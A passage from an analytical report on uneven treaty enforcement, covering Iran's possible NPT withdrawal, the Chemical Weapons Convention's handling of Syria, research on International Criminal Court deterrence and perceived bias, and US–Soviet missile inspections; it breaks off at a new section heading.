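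Iran's leadership has reasons to delay leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A member must give three months' notice, which would give Iran's enemies a new reason to attack during that time. Leaving would also strain relations with Russia, which supplies the fuel for Bushehr, and with China, both of which have defended Iran as a member of the treaty. The threat to leave is useful only until Iran carries it out. Officially, Iran still tells the International Atomic Energy Agency that it is committed to resuming full safeguards once conditions permit. But leaders who faced similar choices have been killed. Saddam Hussein was hanged, rebels killed Muammar Gaddafi, and the war that began in February 2026 killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Khamenei's successors may weigh the penalty for leaving differently from a government that fears only sanctions.

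Formal withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty may be a poor guide to how a state responds to an attack. After Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, Iraq stayed in the treaty and continued to admit inspectors. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) found that the raid led Iraq to begin a covert weapons programme in earnest, which inspectors did not discover until after the Gulf War. Others reply that the raid closed off the quickest route to a bomb. Both claims can be true, which suggests that bombing can delay a programme while making it harder to detect. In some ways this outcome is more likely in Iran than it was in Iraq, because Iran already has the technical knowledge and may still have its enriched uranium.

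Other governments have so far shown little sign of changing course. No other member has announced that it is leaving the treaty since June 2025. The Board found Iran in non-compliance that month with 19 votes in favour, and the resolution of September 2026, after two rounds of strikes, got 23. Some Board seats changed hands in between, so the rise is not a reliable measure of opinion, but the attacks plainly did not turn the Board against acting on Iran's breaches. The 2026 resolution's co-sponsors included Chile, Peru and Argentina, which are not obviously dependent on Israel.

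These governments probably see themselves as unlike Iran. Most non-nuclear members have no powerful enemy, no enriched uranium and no unexplained uranium traces, so the strikes barely change their *q*. South Africa dismantled its bombs and nobody attacked it for having had them. The states with most reason to see the strikes as a warning are those with a hostile nuclear power nearby and some capacity to build a weapon. There are few of these, and they would hide any change of plan. Eighteen months without visible defections is therefore reassuring about the treaty's membership but little evidence of what its most exposed members have decided.

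## The chemical weapons ban and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it lets no member keep the weapons it bans. Its 193 members, including the United States, Russia and China, promise never to develop, produce, hold or use chemical weapons. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks compliance. Because members have nearly the same duties, uneven treatment under this treaty must come mostly from how they monitor each other, judge breaches and respond to them.

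### The same duties for everyone

Each member must declare its chemical weapons and the plants that made them, destroy both while inspectors watch, and open its civil chemical industry to routine inspection. The treaty sorts chemicals into schedules by how dangerous they are and how much peaceful use they have. Sarin, a nerve agent, is in Schedule 1, while Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk. Inspectors visit the most dangerous sites most often. According to the American Chemical Society, a country's single small-scale Schedule 1 facility receives an average of two inspections a year. The same rules apply to American, Russian and Belgian plants.

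Russia declared roughly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023. The OPCW has verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes worldwide, so the two largest military powers account for over nine-tenths of the total.

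Russia and the United States were both very late in destroying their chemical weapons. The treaty gave its members until 2007, or 2012 at the latest with an extension. In 2011, when it was clear that both countries would miss the final date, the members voted 101 to 1, with Iran opposed, to let them continue without penalty under extra reporting and visits. The members were also lenient with weaker states. The same decision covered Libya, and Albania had gone unpunished for missing its deadline in 2007. Inspectors could see the declared stocks shrinking, which gave the members the same reason to be patient with each late country.

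The treaty is slightly less equal in practice than on paper. A 1998 American law allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples abroad for analysis. The treaty contains neither exception. Countries with large chemical industries also get reserved seats on the 41-member Executive Council, which handles compliance between the members' annual conferences. But no country on the Council has a veto or a permanent seat, and Russia lost its seat in an election in November 2023.

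### An inspection nobody has demanded

The treaty's strongest tool is the challenge inspection. Any member can require the OPCW to inspect any place on another member's territory, with as little as 12 hours' notice, and the accused government cannot refuse (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The OPCW's Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours, and only if three-quarters of all its members judge the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. A protected state would therefore need 31 votes to stop an inspection, but only one friendly permanent member to block a UN Security Council resolution.

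The accused state can cover sensitive equipment and restrict access to some rooms, provided it tries to show its compliance in other ways. It also has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site.

No government has demanded a challenge inspection in 29 years. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty but never asked for one. Cuba accused the United States of violations at its Guantánamo Bay base but did not request one either.

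Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, say that states don't request challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator, so they want any AI treaty to start inspections automatically. Their explanation is plausible for Syria, but Russia did not have the votes to block an inspection there, so its influence must have worked through the accusers' fear of a wider quarrel. The explanation doesn't fit the American accusation against Iran, because the United States was the strongest state in the world and Iran had few powerful friends.

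Some other explanations are more practical. An accuser has to name a location, which may reveal how its spies found it. A government might clear out a small laboratory in 108 hours, and an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and make the suspect look innocent. The suspect could also retaliate by demanding to see the accuser's military sites. Governments can also use milder options, such as formal questions. In October 2021, 45 members put questions to Russia about the poisoning of opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent, and Russia replied with questions of its own.

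These reasons reinforce each other over time, because the longer nobody uses the procedure, the more extreme the first request will seem. The Arms Control Association (2021) has urged members to set a precedent. A good first case would probably be a minor one, in which the accused had little to lose by cooperating.

### Syria joins the treaty

In August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, and killed more than 1,000 people by American estimates. The United States blamed President Bashar al-Assad's government and threatened air strikes. According to L'Orient Today, Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons to avoid the strikes, under pressure from both Washington and Moscow. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013.

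Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Foreign ships had taken the last of them out of the country by June 2014, in the middle of a civil war, and other members of the treaty destroyed them. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. The great powers had cooperated and Syria had believed the threat of force, but both conditions were missing for most of the following decade.

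Syrian helicopters began dropping chlorine in 2014. Governments may own chlorine for its many civil uses but may not use it as a weapon. The OPCW's fact-finding mission could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon but had no mandate to say who. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russian support, set up the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to name those responsible.

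The joint investigators blamed Syrian forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. They also blamed the armed group Islamic State for attacks in 2015 and 2016. Russia, Syria's patron, had helped create the investigating body, but its findings did not lead to punishment by the Council. Russia and China vetoed sanctions there in February 2017.

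Russia then ended the investigation. In October 2017 it vetoed a renewal that had 11 votes in favour, according to the UN, two days before the investigators reported on Khan Shaykhun. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* reports that Russia then rejected their conclusions and said the mechanism needed reform. On 17 November Russia vetoed even a 30-day extension. By then the Council had failed to renew the mandate four times in three weeks.

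### From a veto to a majority vote

Britain and its allies then took the question to the OPCW's conference of members, where each government has one vote and substantive decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast. More than 64 members had to agree to hold a special session, and they did (Sanders-Zakre, 2018, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*).

On 27 June 2018 the conference gave the OPCW's staff the power to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The vote was 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions (McLeish, *Chemical weapons*). The 82 votes in favour were 77% of the votes cast but only 42% of the membership. Ghana, Nigeria, Mexico and Saudi Arabia voted in favour, so the majority was not simply a Western bloc. China, India, Iran and South Africa joined Russia and Syria in voting against.

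The majority had to win another vote to fund the work. In October 2018 the budget got 27 votes in the Executive Council, one short of the required two-thirds of all members. In November the full conference passed it by 99 to 27. It also rejected, by 82 to 30, a proposal from Russia and China to send the plans to a new working group. Russia had already tried another approach that April, when Dutch intelligence officers caught Russian military agents near the OPCW's headquarters preparing to hack into its networks and escorted them out of the country.

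The new Investigation and Identification Team has issued five reports on seven attacks.

| Report | Attack | Whom the team held responsible |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 (sarin twice, chlorine once) | Syrian air force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 (chlorine) | Syrian air force |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 (chlorine) | Syrian air force |
| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 (mustard agent) | Islamic State |
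| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 (cylinder dropped from a helicopter) | Syrian air force |

The team must have "reasonable grounds" for its conclusions, the same standard that UN commissions of inquiry use and a lower one than a criminal court needs to convict. In the Kafr Zeita case, the team weighed several competing hypotheses over almost two years, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026).

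After the first report, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons it still had and the places where it had made and stored those used at Ltamenah. Syria declared neither. In April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. No member had received such a penalty before.

Syria lost its vote, its right to stand for the Council and its right to hold office in the organisation. Abdulghany notes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that it kept its membership and could still attend meetings and submit documents. These penalties probably mattered little to a government that was winning a war with Russian air support. Punishment severe enough to hurt came from outside the treaty, when the United States bombed a Syrian air base in 2017 and joined Britain and France in bombing three sites in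 2018.

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three governments should have demanded an inspection in 2018 instead of bombing. It also questions their choice of the research centre at Barzeh as one of the three targets, since OPCW inspectors had visited it a few months earlier and reported nothing inconsistent with the treaty. A Syrian refusal would have strengthened the case for force. But an inspection would have added less in Syria than elsewhere, because the Council had allowed inspectors since 2013 to visit almost any site that a member named, and finding stored chlorine would have proved very little.

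Reports of new attacks largely stopped after May 2019, nearly a year before the team named anyone responsible, so its published findings can't explain the decline. The bombing and the prospect of exposure may have contributed. The change in the war may have too, since by then Assad had won back most of the country and had less use for chemical weapons.

### What inspectors found after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and he fled to Russia. The new government let inspectors go where they wanted and interview former weapons scientists, and gave them boxes of records. Assad's government had declared 26 locations. Inspectors now have information on more than 100 others, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

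In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of these places. UN Geneva (2026) reported that some of the rockets were of the type that hit Ghouta. Syria amended its declaration in June, and in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's director-general, told members in November that this was the first destruction of declared chemical weapons inspectors had verified in Syria since 2014. Syria's state news agency reported that inspectors had also identified more suspected weapons equipment that month (Ibrahim, 2026).

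The OPCW's staff had said for years that Syria's declaration was inaccurate and incomplete, and they were right. But in 12 years of work, with unusually wide powers of access on paper, they had not been able to find the weapons. Finding them depended on having a government that wanted the inspectors to succeed. Even now detection is imperfect. Before inspectors could examine them, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army is investigating how.

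On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, on a proposal from Qatar with 66 co-sponsors. The 2021 decision had required Syria first to complete everything the Council had demanded in 2020, including settling all the open questions about its declaration. By Abdulghany's count, 19 of the 26 questions were still open. In November 2025 the members had avoided this requirement by letting the Council consider progress instead of completion, and had added that this created no precedent.

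The members had a reason for leniency that related to the breach, since the new government was cooperating, unlike the old one. Keeping the penalty would also have repeated the mistake made with Iraq, which got no relief for disarming. But if members can waive a condition for one state and deny that the waiver applies to others, the next suspended government will have little idea what it must do to regain its rights. The members could have avoided this by adopting a general rule for restoring rights in stages as inspectors confirm a state's progress.

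### Is the OPCW politicised?

The best evidence for the charge predates the Syrian war and concerns the United States. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the OPCW's first director-general, and the members unanimously re-elected him in 2000. By early 2002 he was trying to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have sent inspectors there while the Bush administration was making its case against Saddam Hussein. The administration accused him of mismanagement and demanded his resignation. When he refused, it called a special session of the members, who dismissed him that April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

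An international labour tribunal ruled in 2003 that the director-general's dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation. Iraq may not have been the only reason for it, since the United States also had real complaints about the organisation's finances. Still, a director-general who can lose the job for annoying the largest contributor is less independent than the treaty intends. The British government noted in Parallel Parliament's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018) that no member had called a special session between 2002 and the one that created the investigation team. Majorities used the same procedure first to remove an official on bad grounds and later to bypass a Russian veto.

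Russia objected to the team mainly on legal grounds. It argued that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states, and that naming a culprit is such a measure. Iran added that the treaty doesn't give the OPCW's staff the task of naming culprits. Supporters replied that the treaty lets the members' conference review compliance and take up any matter within the treaty's scope, as the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) sets out. They have the better argument, because a report that names a perpetrator doesn't compel anyone to act. Some opponents said that the members should have amended the treaty instead, but a single negative vote at an amendment conference defeats an amendment, so Russia would have regained its veto.

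The dispute over Douma concerns the evidence about an attack there in April 2018. The fact-finding mission concluded that someone had probably used chlorine. In 2019 leaked documents revealed that two OPCW inspectors disagreed with how their colleagues had handled the case. One of them, an engineer, thought the gas cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Russia and Syria had said from the start that rebels staged the attack, and the leaks gave them support from inside the organisation. When Russia invited Bustani to speak about the case at the Security Council in October 2020, Western members blocked him.

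The OPCW replied that the engineer had played only a minor part in the inquiry and that the other inspector had left before most of the analysis. This was relevant but did not answer the engineering question, which the investigation team answered in January 2023. The team commissioned new modelling from outside experts, found no support for the claim of staging, and concluded that at least one Syrian helicopter had dropped two cylinders, killing 43 people. Its account is far more complete than the dissenters', but the OPCW would have lost less trust if it had answered the substance of their objections in 2019.

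The discoveries of 2026 count against the broader claim that Western governments invented the case against Syria. Syria's new rulers have a strong motive to blame Assad, but international inspectors examined the bombs. The finds prove that Syria hid weapons, though they don't show who carried out each attack. The inspectors now have records that may help to settle that.

China complains more generally that, because of geopolitics, the OPCW now votes constantly instead of keeping to its tradition of consensus (China Daily, 2025). That description is accurate, but consensus would have allowed Syria and Russia to block any finding about Syria.

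### Findings without much punishment

The 2018 vote made it much more likely that a breach by a protected state would lead to a finding. If, in the simple model, the vote raised the chance of a finding from 0.4 to 0.9 and left the chance of a response at 0.2, the protected state's *p* rises from 0.06 to 0.14, still far below the ordinary state's 0.65. The majority controlled the findings and the voting rights, but economic sanctions binding on every government still required Security Council approval.

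The findings did have slower effects. The OPCW passes its evidence to a UN body that builds criminal cases, and by September 2026 Syria was preparing its first court hearing for people linked to the weapons programme, according to CNA's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026). Assad is still in Russia. Prosecution became possible because he lost the war, much as Duterte was arrested after he lost his protection at home.

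The team's standing mandate to name perpetrators covers only Syria. Elsewhere, the OPCW can help to identify an attacker only if the government of the territory where the attack happened asks. Its experts found the riot-control agent CS, which the treaty bans as a method of warfare, in samples from the front line in Ukraine in 2024 and 2025, but did not report who had used it. Ukraine accuses Russia, which denies it.

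In November 2025, according to Oman's Foreign Ministry, Oman and other members of a group of 23 countries condemned Israel's use of riot-control agents against Palestinians. Israel has not ratified the treaty, but Palestine joined in 2018 and can ask for the same help as Ukraine. Russia is a nuclear power and Israel is a close American ally. If either country were the suspect, the governments that voted to investigate Assad would have to decide whether to support an inquiry that might have much worse consequences for them than the Assad investigation did.

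## What studies have measured about double standards and compliance

The cases so far cannot show how governments would have behaved if enforcement had been even. Researchers have studied this question with statistics on wars and treaties, and with survey experiments, in which people read randomly assigned versions of the same story and then give their opinions. Most of this work measures something related, such as whether a court changes conduct at all or whether people approve of it. Very little of it varies how selective the enforcement is.

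### Does the court deter killing?

Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, followed 101 countries with a history of civil war from 1989 to 2011. In that period, 52 of the countries joined the court. The study used a dataset built from media reports to count the civilians whom government forces deliberately killed each year. After controlling for the type of government, ongoing civil war, killings by rebels and whether the court existed yet, Jo and Simmons estimated that joining reduces the number of civilians a government kills by about 47%.

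Active prosecutors also seemed to reduce killings. One more investigation a year, averaged over three years, reduced killings by 43%. Each step towards stronger domestic laws against international crimes reduced them by about 39%. The court had less effect on rebels, and mainly deterred those seeking legitimacy.

These are very large effects for a court that convicted nobody before 2012. Jo and Simmons explain them partly by what they call social deterrence. A government that joins has publicly accepted a standard, and it can lose foreign aid and support at home if it breaks that standard. Their figures fit this explanation. In member countries, each additional human rights organisation was associated with three to six fewer killings, while in non-members it made almost no difference. Foreign aid followed the same pattern.

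Another possible explanation is that governments join the court when they are already becoming less violent. Suppose that 100 governments each kill 100 civilians a year, and that half of them cut the figure to 50 for reasons unrelated to the court. If only those governments join, a simple comparison of members and non-members will make it look as if joining halved the killing, even if the court had no effect. Jo and Simmons tried to address this by matching members with comparable non-members, and got similar results. But matching can only use recorded traits, and they concede that it does not fully solve the problem.

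Other researchers have reached different conclusions. *Conditional Deterrence*, a thesis at Emory University, found that joining the court was associated with more violence against civilians, although aid from the court's members reduced it. According to Dancy (2024), some scholars expect the court to deter at least some atrocities, others expect no deterrence, and others expect it to increase violence. The 0.53 is therefore one serious estimate rather than an established fact.

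Even if the estimate is right, it does not measure the harm done by selective enforcement, because there was no more even-handed court to compare with. Every full investigation the court had opened by 2011 was in Africa, so the estimate suggests that a court can still deter when its investigations are concentrated in one region. This gives some support to the view that uneven enforcement is better than none. But if deterrence depends largely on stigma, a reputation for bias should weaken it, and data that end in 2011 cannot show whether the disputes since then have weakened deterrence.

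### Reciprocity in war

The political scientist James Morrow assembled data on compliance with the laws of war in every war between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to the Gulf War of 1991. According to Chilton's review of Morrow's work, the data split each war into pairs of enemies and contain ratings of how well each side complied in nine areas, including the treatment of prisoners and the protection of civilians.

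In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, Morrow argues that these laws work mainly because enemies enforce them on each other. When both sides have ratified the relevant treaty, each is more likely to respond in kind to the other's conduct. Democracies that ratify are more likely to comply, but ratification makes no difference to the behaviour of non-democracies. Compliance is worst where individual soldiers have the most scope to break the rules, as in the treatment of prisoners, because a government cannot supervise every soldier in the way it can decide not to use poison gas.

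If Morrow is right, selective enforcement by outsiders should matter little in war, because an enemy can retaliate even if the Security Council will not act. But Morrow's book, *Order within Anarchy*, also finds that violations come early in wars, when neither side has had much chance to respond to the other and both are acting on expectations. A government that has watched its enemy get away with atrocities elsewhere may expect to suffer them too, and so break the rules first. Past impunity could plausibly reduce compliance in this way, but the idea cannot be tested with ratification data.

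Third parties may matter more when the target is civilians. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a study of wars between states, argues that governments refrain from targeting civilians when they think third parties, especially democracies, are likely enough to coerce them. A state protected from enforcement has reason to doubt that third parties will act. If this account is right and fear of retaliation also restrains governments, selective enforcement does the most damage to compliance when a protected state fights an enemy too weak to retaliate in kind.

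### The nuclear treaty and the missing comparison

Researchers disagree about whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty itself has reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) summarised 13 quantitative studies of the question. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from the American think tank CSIS, reports that such studies have found varied results and discusses whether statistics can identify the effect at all.

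The effect of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty is again hard to measure because governments choose whether to join, and one that never wanted nuclear weapons gives up nothing by promising not to build them. Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this by estimating how inclined each government already was to make such commitments, and concluded that joining makes a state less likely to seek nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* gives two of their reasons. Membership reduces uncertainty about what other governments are doing, so cheating has worse consequences, and it lets domestic politics help hold governments to their promises.

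Their correction is an improvement, but it can only adjust for an inclination that shows up in a government's other choices. Nearly every state has also joined, which leaves very few outsiders for comparison. Few governments have ever seriously pursued a weapon, so reclassifying two or three of them can change the results a good deal.

None of these studies measures how unfairness affects the treaty. The lenient treatment of Israel and India was public knowledge among all members, so researchers have no comparison group of similar states that did not know about it.

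### Justice for other people

Survey experiments avoid some of these problems because they randomly assign what participants read. However, they measure opinions, which are more about legitimacy than compliance.

Chapman and Chaudoin (2017), in *Public Reactions to International Legal Institutions*, surveyed 1,000 people in Kyrgyzstan, which has signed but not ratified the statute of the International Criminal Court. In 2010, violence between ethnic Kyrgyz and the Uzbek minority killed about 470 people in the south of the country. Half of the respondents read a suggestion that the court should investigate violence in other countries, and 83% of those who answered thought this was a good thing. The other half read the same suggestion about the violence in southern Kyrgyzstan, and approval was 73%.

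Approval fell more near the violence, from 82% to 66% in the affected regions and from 84% to 76% in the rest of the country. Among Uzbeks in the affected regions, who had suffered most, it fell by about 23 percentage points, roughly twice as much as among their neighbours. That figure is imprecise because the sample included only about 84 of them. Still, it suggests that perpetrators and their friends are not the only people who resist an investigation. Interviewers reported that people in and around Osh thought the question should have come up in 2010 and did not want to disturb the stability they had regained. People who had heard of the court reacted much as others did, which suggests that publicity may do little to win support.

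Other countries show a similar pattern. Chapman and Chaudoin note that nearly 80% of Kenyans were happy with the court's investigations in November 2010, but that approval fell sharply after it charged prominent politicians. Jo and Simmons cite a poll showing nearly 60% support in late 2011. Meernik, in *Support for International Law and the Impact of Political Norms*, reviews research on the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, where support depended heavily on which side was on trial. Serbs tended to see the tribunal as biased because most of the accused were Serbs. Croats backed the prosecution of Serbs but not of a general they regarded as a war hero.

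A complaint of bias may come from people who would resist even a fair investigation of their own side, though the complaint can still be true. A court that begins to prosecute more evenly will therefore lose support among each new group it reaches, and may not gain as much among the groups it reached earlier.

### What an accusation of bias costs

Zvobgo and Chaudoin (2022), in *Complementarity and Public Views on Overlapping Domestic and International Courts*, tested whether the International Criminal Court could gain public support by explaining that it acts only when national courts fail to. Their experiment, the largest on the court up to that time, included 10,402 people in five countries between 2019 and 2021. Respondents were asked whether they supported an investigation of their own country's conduct or, in South Africa, of cases in other African countries.

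| Country | Support without the explanation | Change with the explanation | Clear statistical effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 25% | +7 points | Yes |
| Georgia | 54% | +1.5 points | No |
| Philippines | 79% | +1.5 points | No |
| United States | 73% | −4 points | Weak at best |
| South Africa | 91% | −2.5 points | Weak |

The court's prosecutors often use this argument, but it mostly failed to persuade respondents. Zvobgo and Chaudoin suspect that people in former colonies hear it as a foreign judgment that their local courts are not good enough. They tested only one procedural argument, so their result does not show that people are indifferent to fair procedure. They did not tell respondents that the court would apply the same standard to stronger countries.

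In an extra part of the American survey, closer to the subject of double standards, some respondents read allegations that the court is biased against the United States. Support for the investigation dropped from about 73% to 66%. Adding the explanation about national courts left support at 66%, but adding a message about the court's work for human rights brought it back to 72%.

A drop of about seven points from a single paragraph is worth taking seriously, although a second paragraph reversed it. But this experiment tested the charge that the court singles out the respondents' own country, whereas African and Arab governments complain that it spares the powerful. A citizen of a weak country might react more strongly to that complaint, since it suggests that the rule serves other people's interests, or more weakly, since it does not threaten anyone they know.

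### Publics and foreign wars

People seem more even-handed when none of the accused are their compatriots. In 2019, 6,258 people in the United States, Britain and France took part in an experiment about a war between an unnamed government and an unnamed rebel group. The descriptions of each side's conduct varied only in whether they said its forces were "following" or "violating" international law. On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval of a side was between 0.35 and 0.40 when it violated the law and between 0.55 and 0.60 when it followed the law. Respondents judged each side on its own conduct, regardless of the other side's.

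Respondents' opinions about what to do moved less. In Britain, for example, support for sending troops to help the government rose from 12% to 16% if its forces obeyed the law. A 2024 follow-up with 549 Americans varied how much the war affected American interests, and found that respondents still took lawful conduct into account when those interests were at stake. Lawful conduct raised approval of the foreign government from 0.43 to 0.53 when little was at stake, and from 0.35 to 0.55 when a lot was.

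These fictional armies had no allies, however. *We Only Care What You Do, Not Who You Are* (2025) varied whether a government that abuses human rights was an American ally. In two experiments, this made little difference to support for military action against it, which challenges the common view that the public applies a double standard. Few direct tests of unequal treatment exist, and this one concerns war, the most extreme response. People might be more lenient towards allies over sanctions or arms sales, which are easier for them to refuse.

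Governments look less impartial than these respondents. In Kaplow's data on nuclear sanctions, they were less likely to punish states that voted with them at the UN. If the experiments are right, leaders who spare an ally are acting more on their own judgment of the national interest than on voters' demands, and a determined opposition could damage them politically for it. This is a large inference from a few studies, all in Western countries.

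A better test would give people matched accounts of two real wars, such as Ukraine and Gaza, vary how outside governments responded to each, and then ask whether people should still obey the rule. Chaudoin and Lim have studied how war-crimes accusations against Russia affect opinion in Turkey, India, Indonesia and South Africa, using experiments with 6,742 respondents. Adding a comparable accusation against a Western ally to such a survey would bring it close to this test.

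### Officials and fair procedure

Legitimacy matters for compliance only if governments respond to it. Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk (2024) studied this in *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?* by surveying 978 officials who see governments at work, from 35 organisations including the IAEA and the World Trade Organization. They described an invented organisation, randomly varying four of its features, and asked the officials whether its members would follow its rules.

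Officials expected more compliance when agreements were enforced by economic sanctions rather than public shaming, a difference of 0.17 on a scale from −2 to 2. They also expected more when all members took part in decisions than when a few powerful states dominated, a difference of about 0.15. Inspections had no clear effect on their expectations compared with governments' own reports, and neither did using outside experts. The result for inspections fits the simple model, in which better detection adds little unless somebody acts on it.

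The finding on fairness is the best available evidence that legitimacy makes governments comply, but it is fairly fragile. The effects are small, and the four features together explain less than 1% of the variation in the answers. When Tokhi and colleagues excluded officials who answered "don't know", the effect of fairness became only marginally significant, while the effect of sanctions remained significant. Only 8.4% of the officials they invited responded. Those who did were predicting what governments would do, and people who work for international organisations may want to believe that fair organisations get results. Tokhi and colleagues also defined fairness as having a voice in making policy, not as equal treatment of those who break it.

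Dembinski and Peters (2019), in *The Power of Justice*, offer a more hopeful reading of African complaints about the court. They argue that governments that denounce double standards may accept the norm itself but object to the procedure by which others apply it. Similarly, people in psychological experiments accept unwelcome decisions more readily when the process was fair. If so, better procedures could win these governments back. The argument fits governments that complain but remain members better than it fits the military governments that gave notice of withdrawal in 2026 while their own forces were under suspicion.

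### From opinions to conduct

Selectivity could reduce compliance through public opinion, but only if people notice the double standard, think less of the institution, and care enough to press their government, and if the government then changes its conduct. The experiments cover the first two steps, and many governments do not face free elections. Politicians can also shape public opinion of an institution. In Kenya, two of the accused politicians formed an alliance, campaigned against the court, and won the next election. A poll taken after such a campaign partly reflects the campaign's effect.

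Complaints by governments are no easier to interpret, because complaining takes little effort and the same charge can be a demand for consistency or a way to deflect criticism. Nor does a complaint necessarily signal any loss of commitment to the rule. The Munich Security Conference's *Standard Deviation* (2024) quotes a 2024 speech by Maneesh Gobin, then foreign minister of Mauritius, who said that his country had voted for the UN resolutions on Ukraine. He regretted that nobody applied the same standards to the Chagos Archipelago, which Mauritius claimed from Britain.

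Leaving a treaty is a more serious step than making a speech, but withdrawals are hard to attribute to selective enforcement. Governments whose own conduct is under examination have more reason to leave, as the court's record suggests. Governments that left would therefore probably show worse conduct than those that stayed, even if selective enforcement had influenced none of them.

The most serious problem is that selectivity hardly varies. The major agreements had protected states from the beginning, so there is no comparable agreement that was enforced evenly. The next best evidence would be a rise in breaches after a protected state escapes punishment, with the largest rise among the governments most likely to identify with the victim. None of the studies described here tests for this.

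| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| People are less willing to see their own side investigated than others | Well supported, with similar patterns in Kyrgyzstan, Kenya and the former Yugoslavia |
| Enemies restrain each other more when both have ratified a treaty | Fairly well supported by one large dataset, though states choose whether to ratify |
| Accusations of bias reduce public support for a court | Supported by one American experiment, which found a moderate and reversible drop |
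| Joining the court reduces killing by governments | Weakly supported, with contradictory results |
| Fair procedures make governments comply | Weakly supported, by officials' predictions and not by conduct |
| Governments break a rule more often after a protected state escapes punishment | Untested |
| Governments break a rule more often after seeing a state that complied suffer anyway | Untested outside the laboratory |

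The last two claims matter most for an agreement's credibility, and the lack of data on them is not evidence that they are false. The nuclear treaty's stable membership is evidence against a large, rapid effect, but the governments with the most reason to react are too few for statistical analysis and unlikely to answer a survey.

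## Equal monitoring: US–Russian missile treaties and the nuclear test network

Monitoring is probably the easiest stage to apply equally, because a treaty can fix in advance who monitors what. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, inspected each other's missile sites under identical rules. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty uses a worldwide network of sensors whose readings go to every government that has signed. Neither arrangement lets anyone choose whom to watch. Disputes have come at later stages, over what the evidence meant and how to respond to it.

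### Inspectors at the factory gate

In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans had insisted on a permanent presence. According to the National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*, Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 and was still making the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile that looks much like it from outside.

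| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors allowed at the other side's factory | 30 | 30 |
| Inspections carried out in the first 60 days | 114 | 31 |
| Own missiles destroyed | 846 | 1,846 |
| Own launchers destroyed | 289 | 825 |

The same rules applied to both countries. The Americans carried out more inspections because the Soviet Union had far more missile sites to visit, not because they were singling it out. The inspection figures come from a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, and the totals destroyed come from the US government's International Information Programs.

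New START, in force from February 2011, limited each country's long-range nuclear weapons. It set rules for inspections and allowed each side 18 a year, ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites without them, according to the US State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). The two governments also kept a shared database of their weapons, notified each other when weapons moved and exchanged data from missile flight tests. The chief US arms control official told reporters at the time that when Russia announced an inspection, the United States would announce one about a day later (Air & Space Forces Magazine).

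By February 2018 the Arms Control Association had counted 252 New START inspections, or 36 a year for seven years, so both governments had used their full quota of 18 a year. No member of the chemical weapons ban has ever demanded a challenge inspection, and the quota probably explains much of the difference. When inspections are routine, a government can order one without accusing the other side of cheating, so it takes no political risk.

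### Why two rivals have little room for favourites

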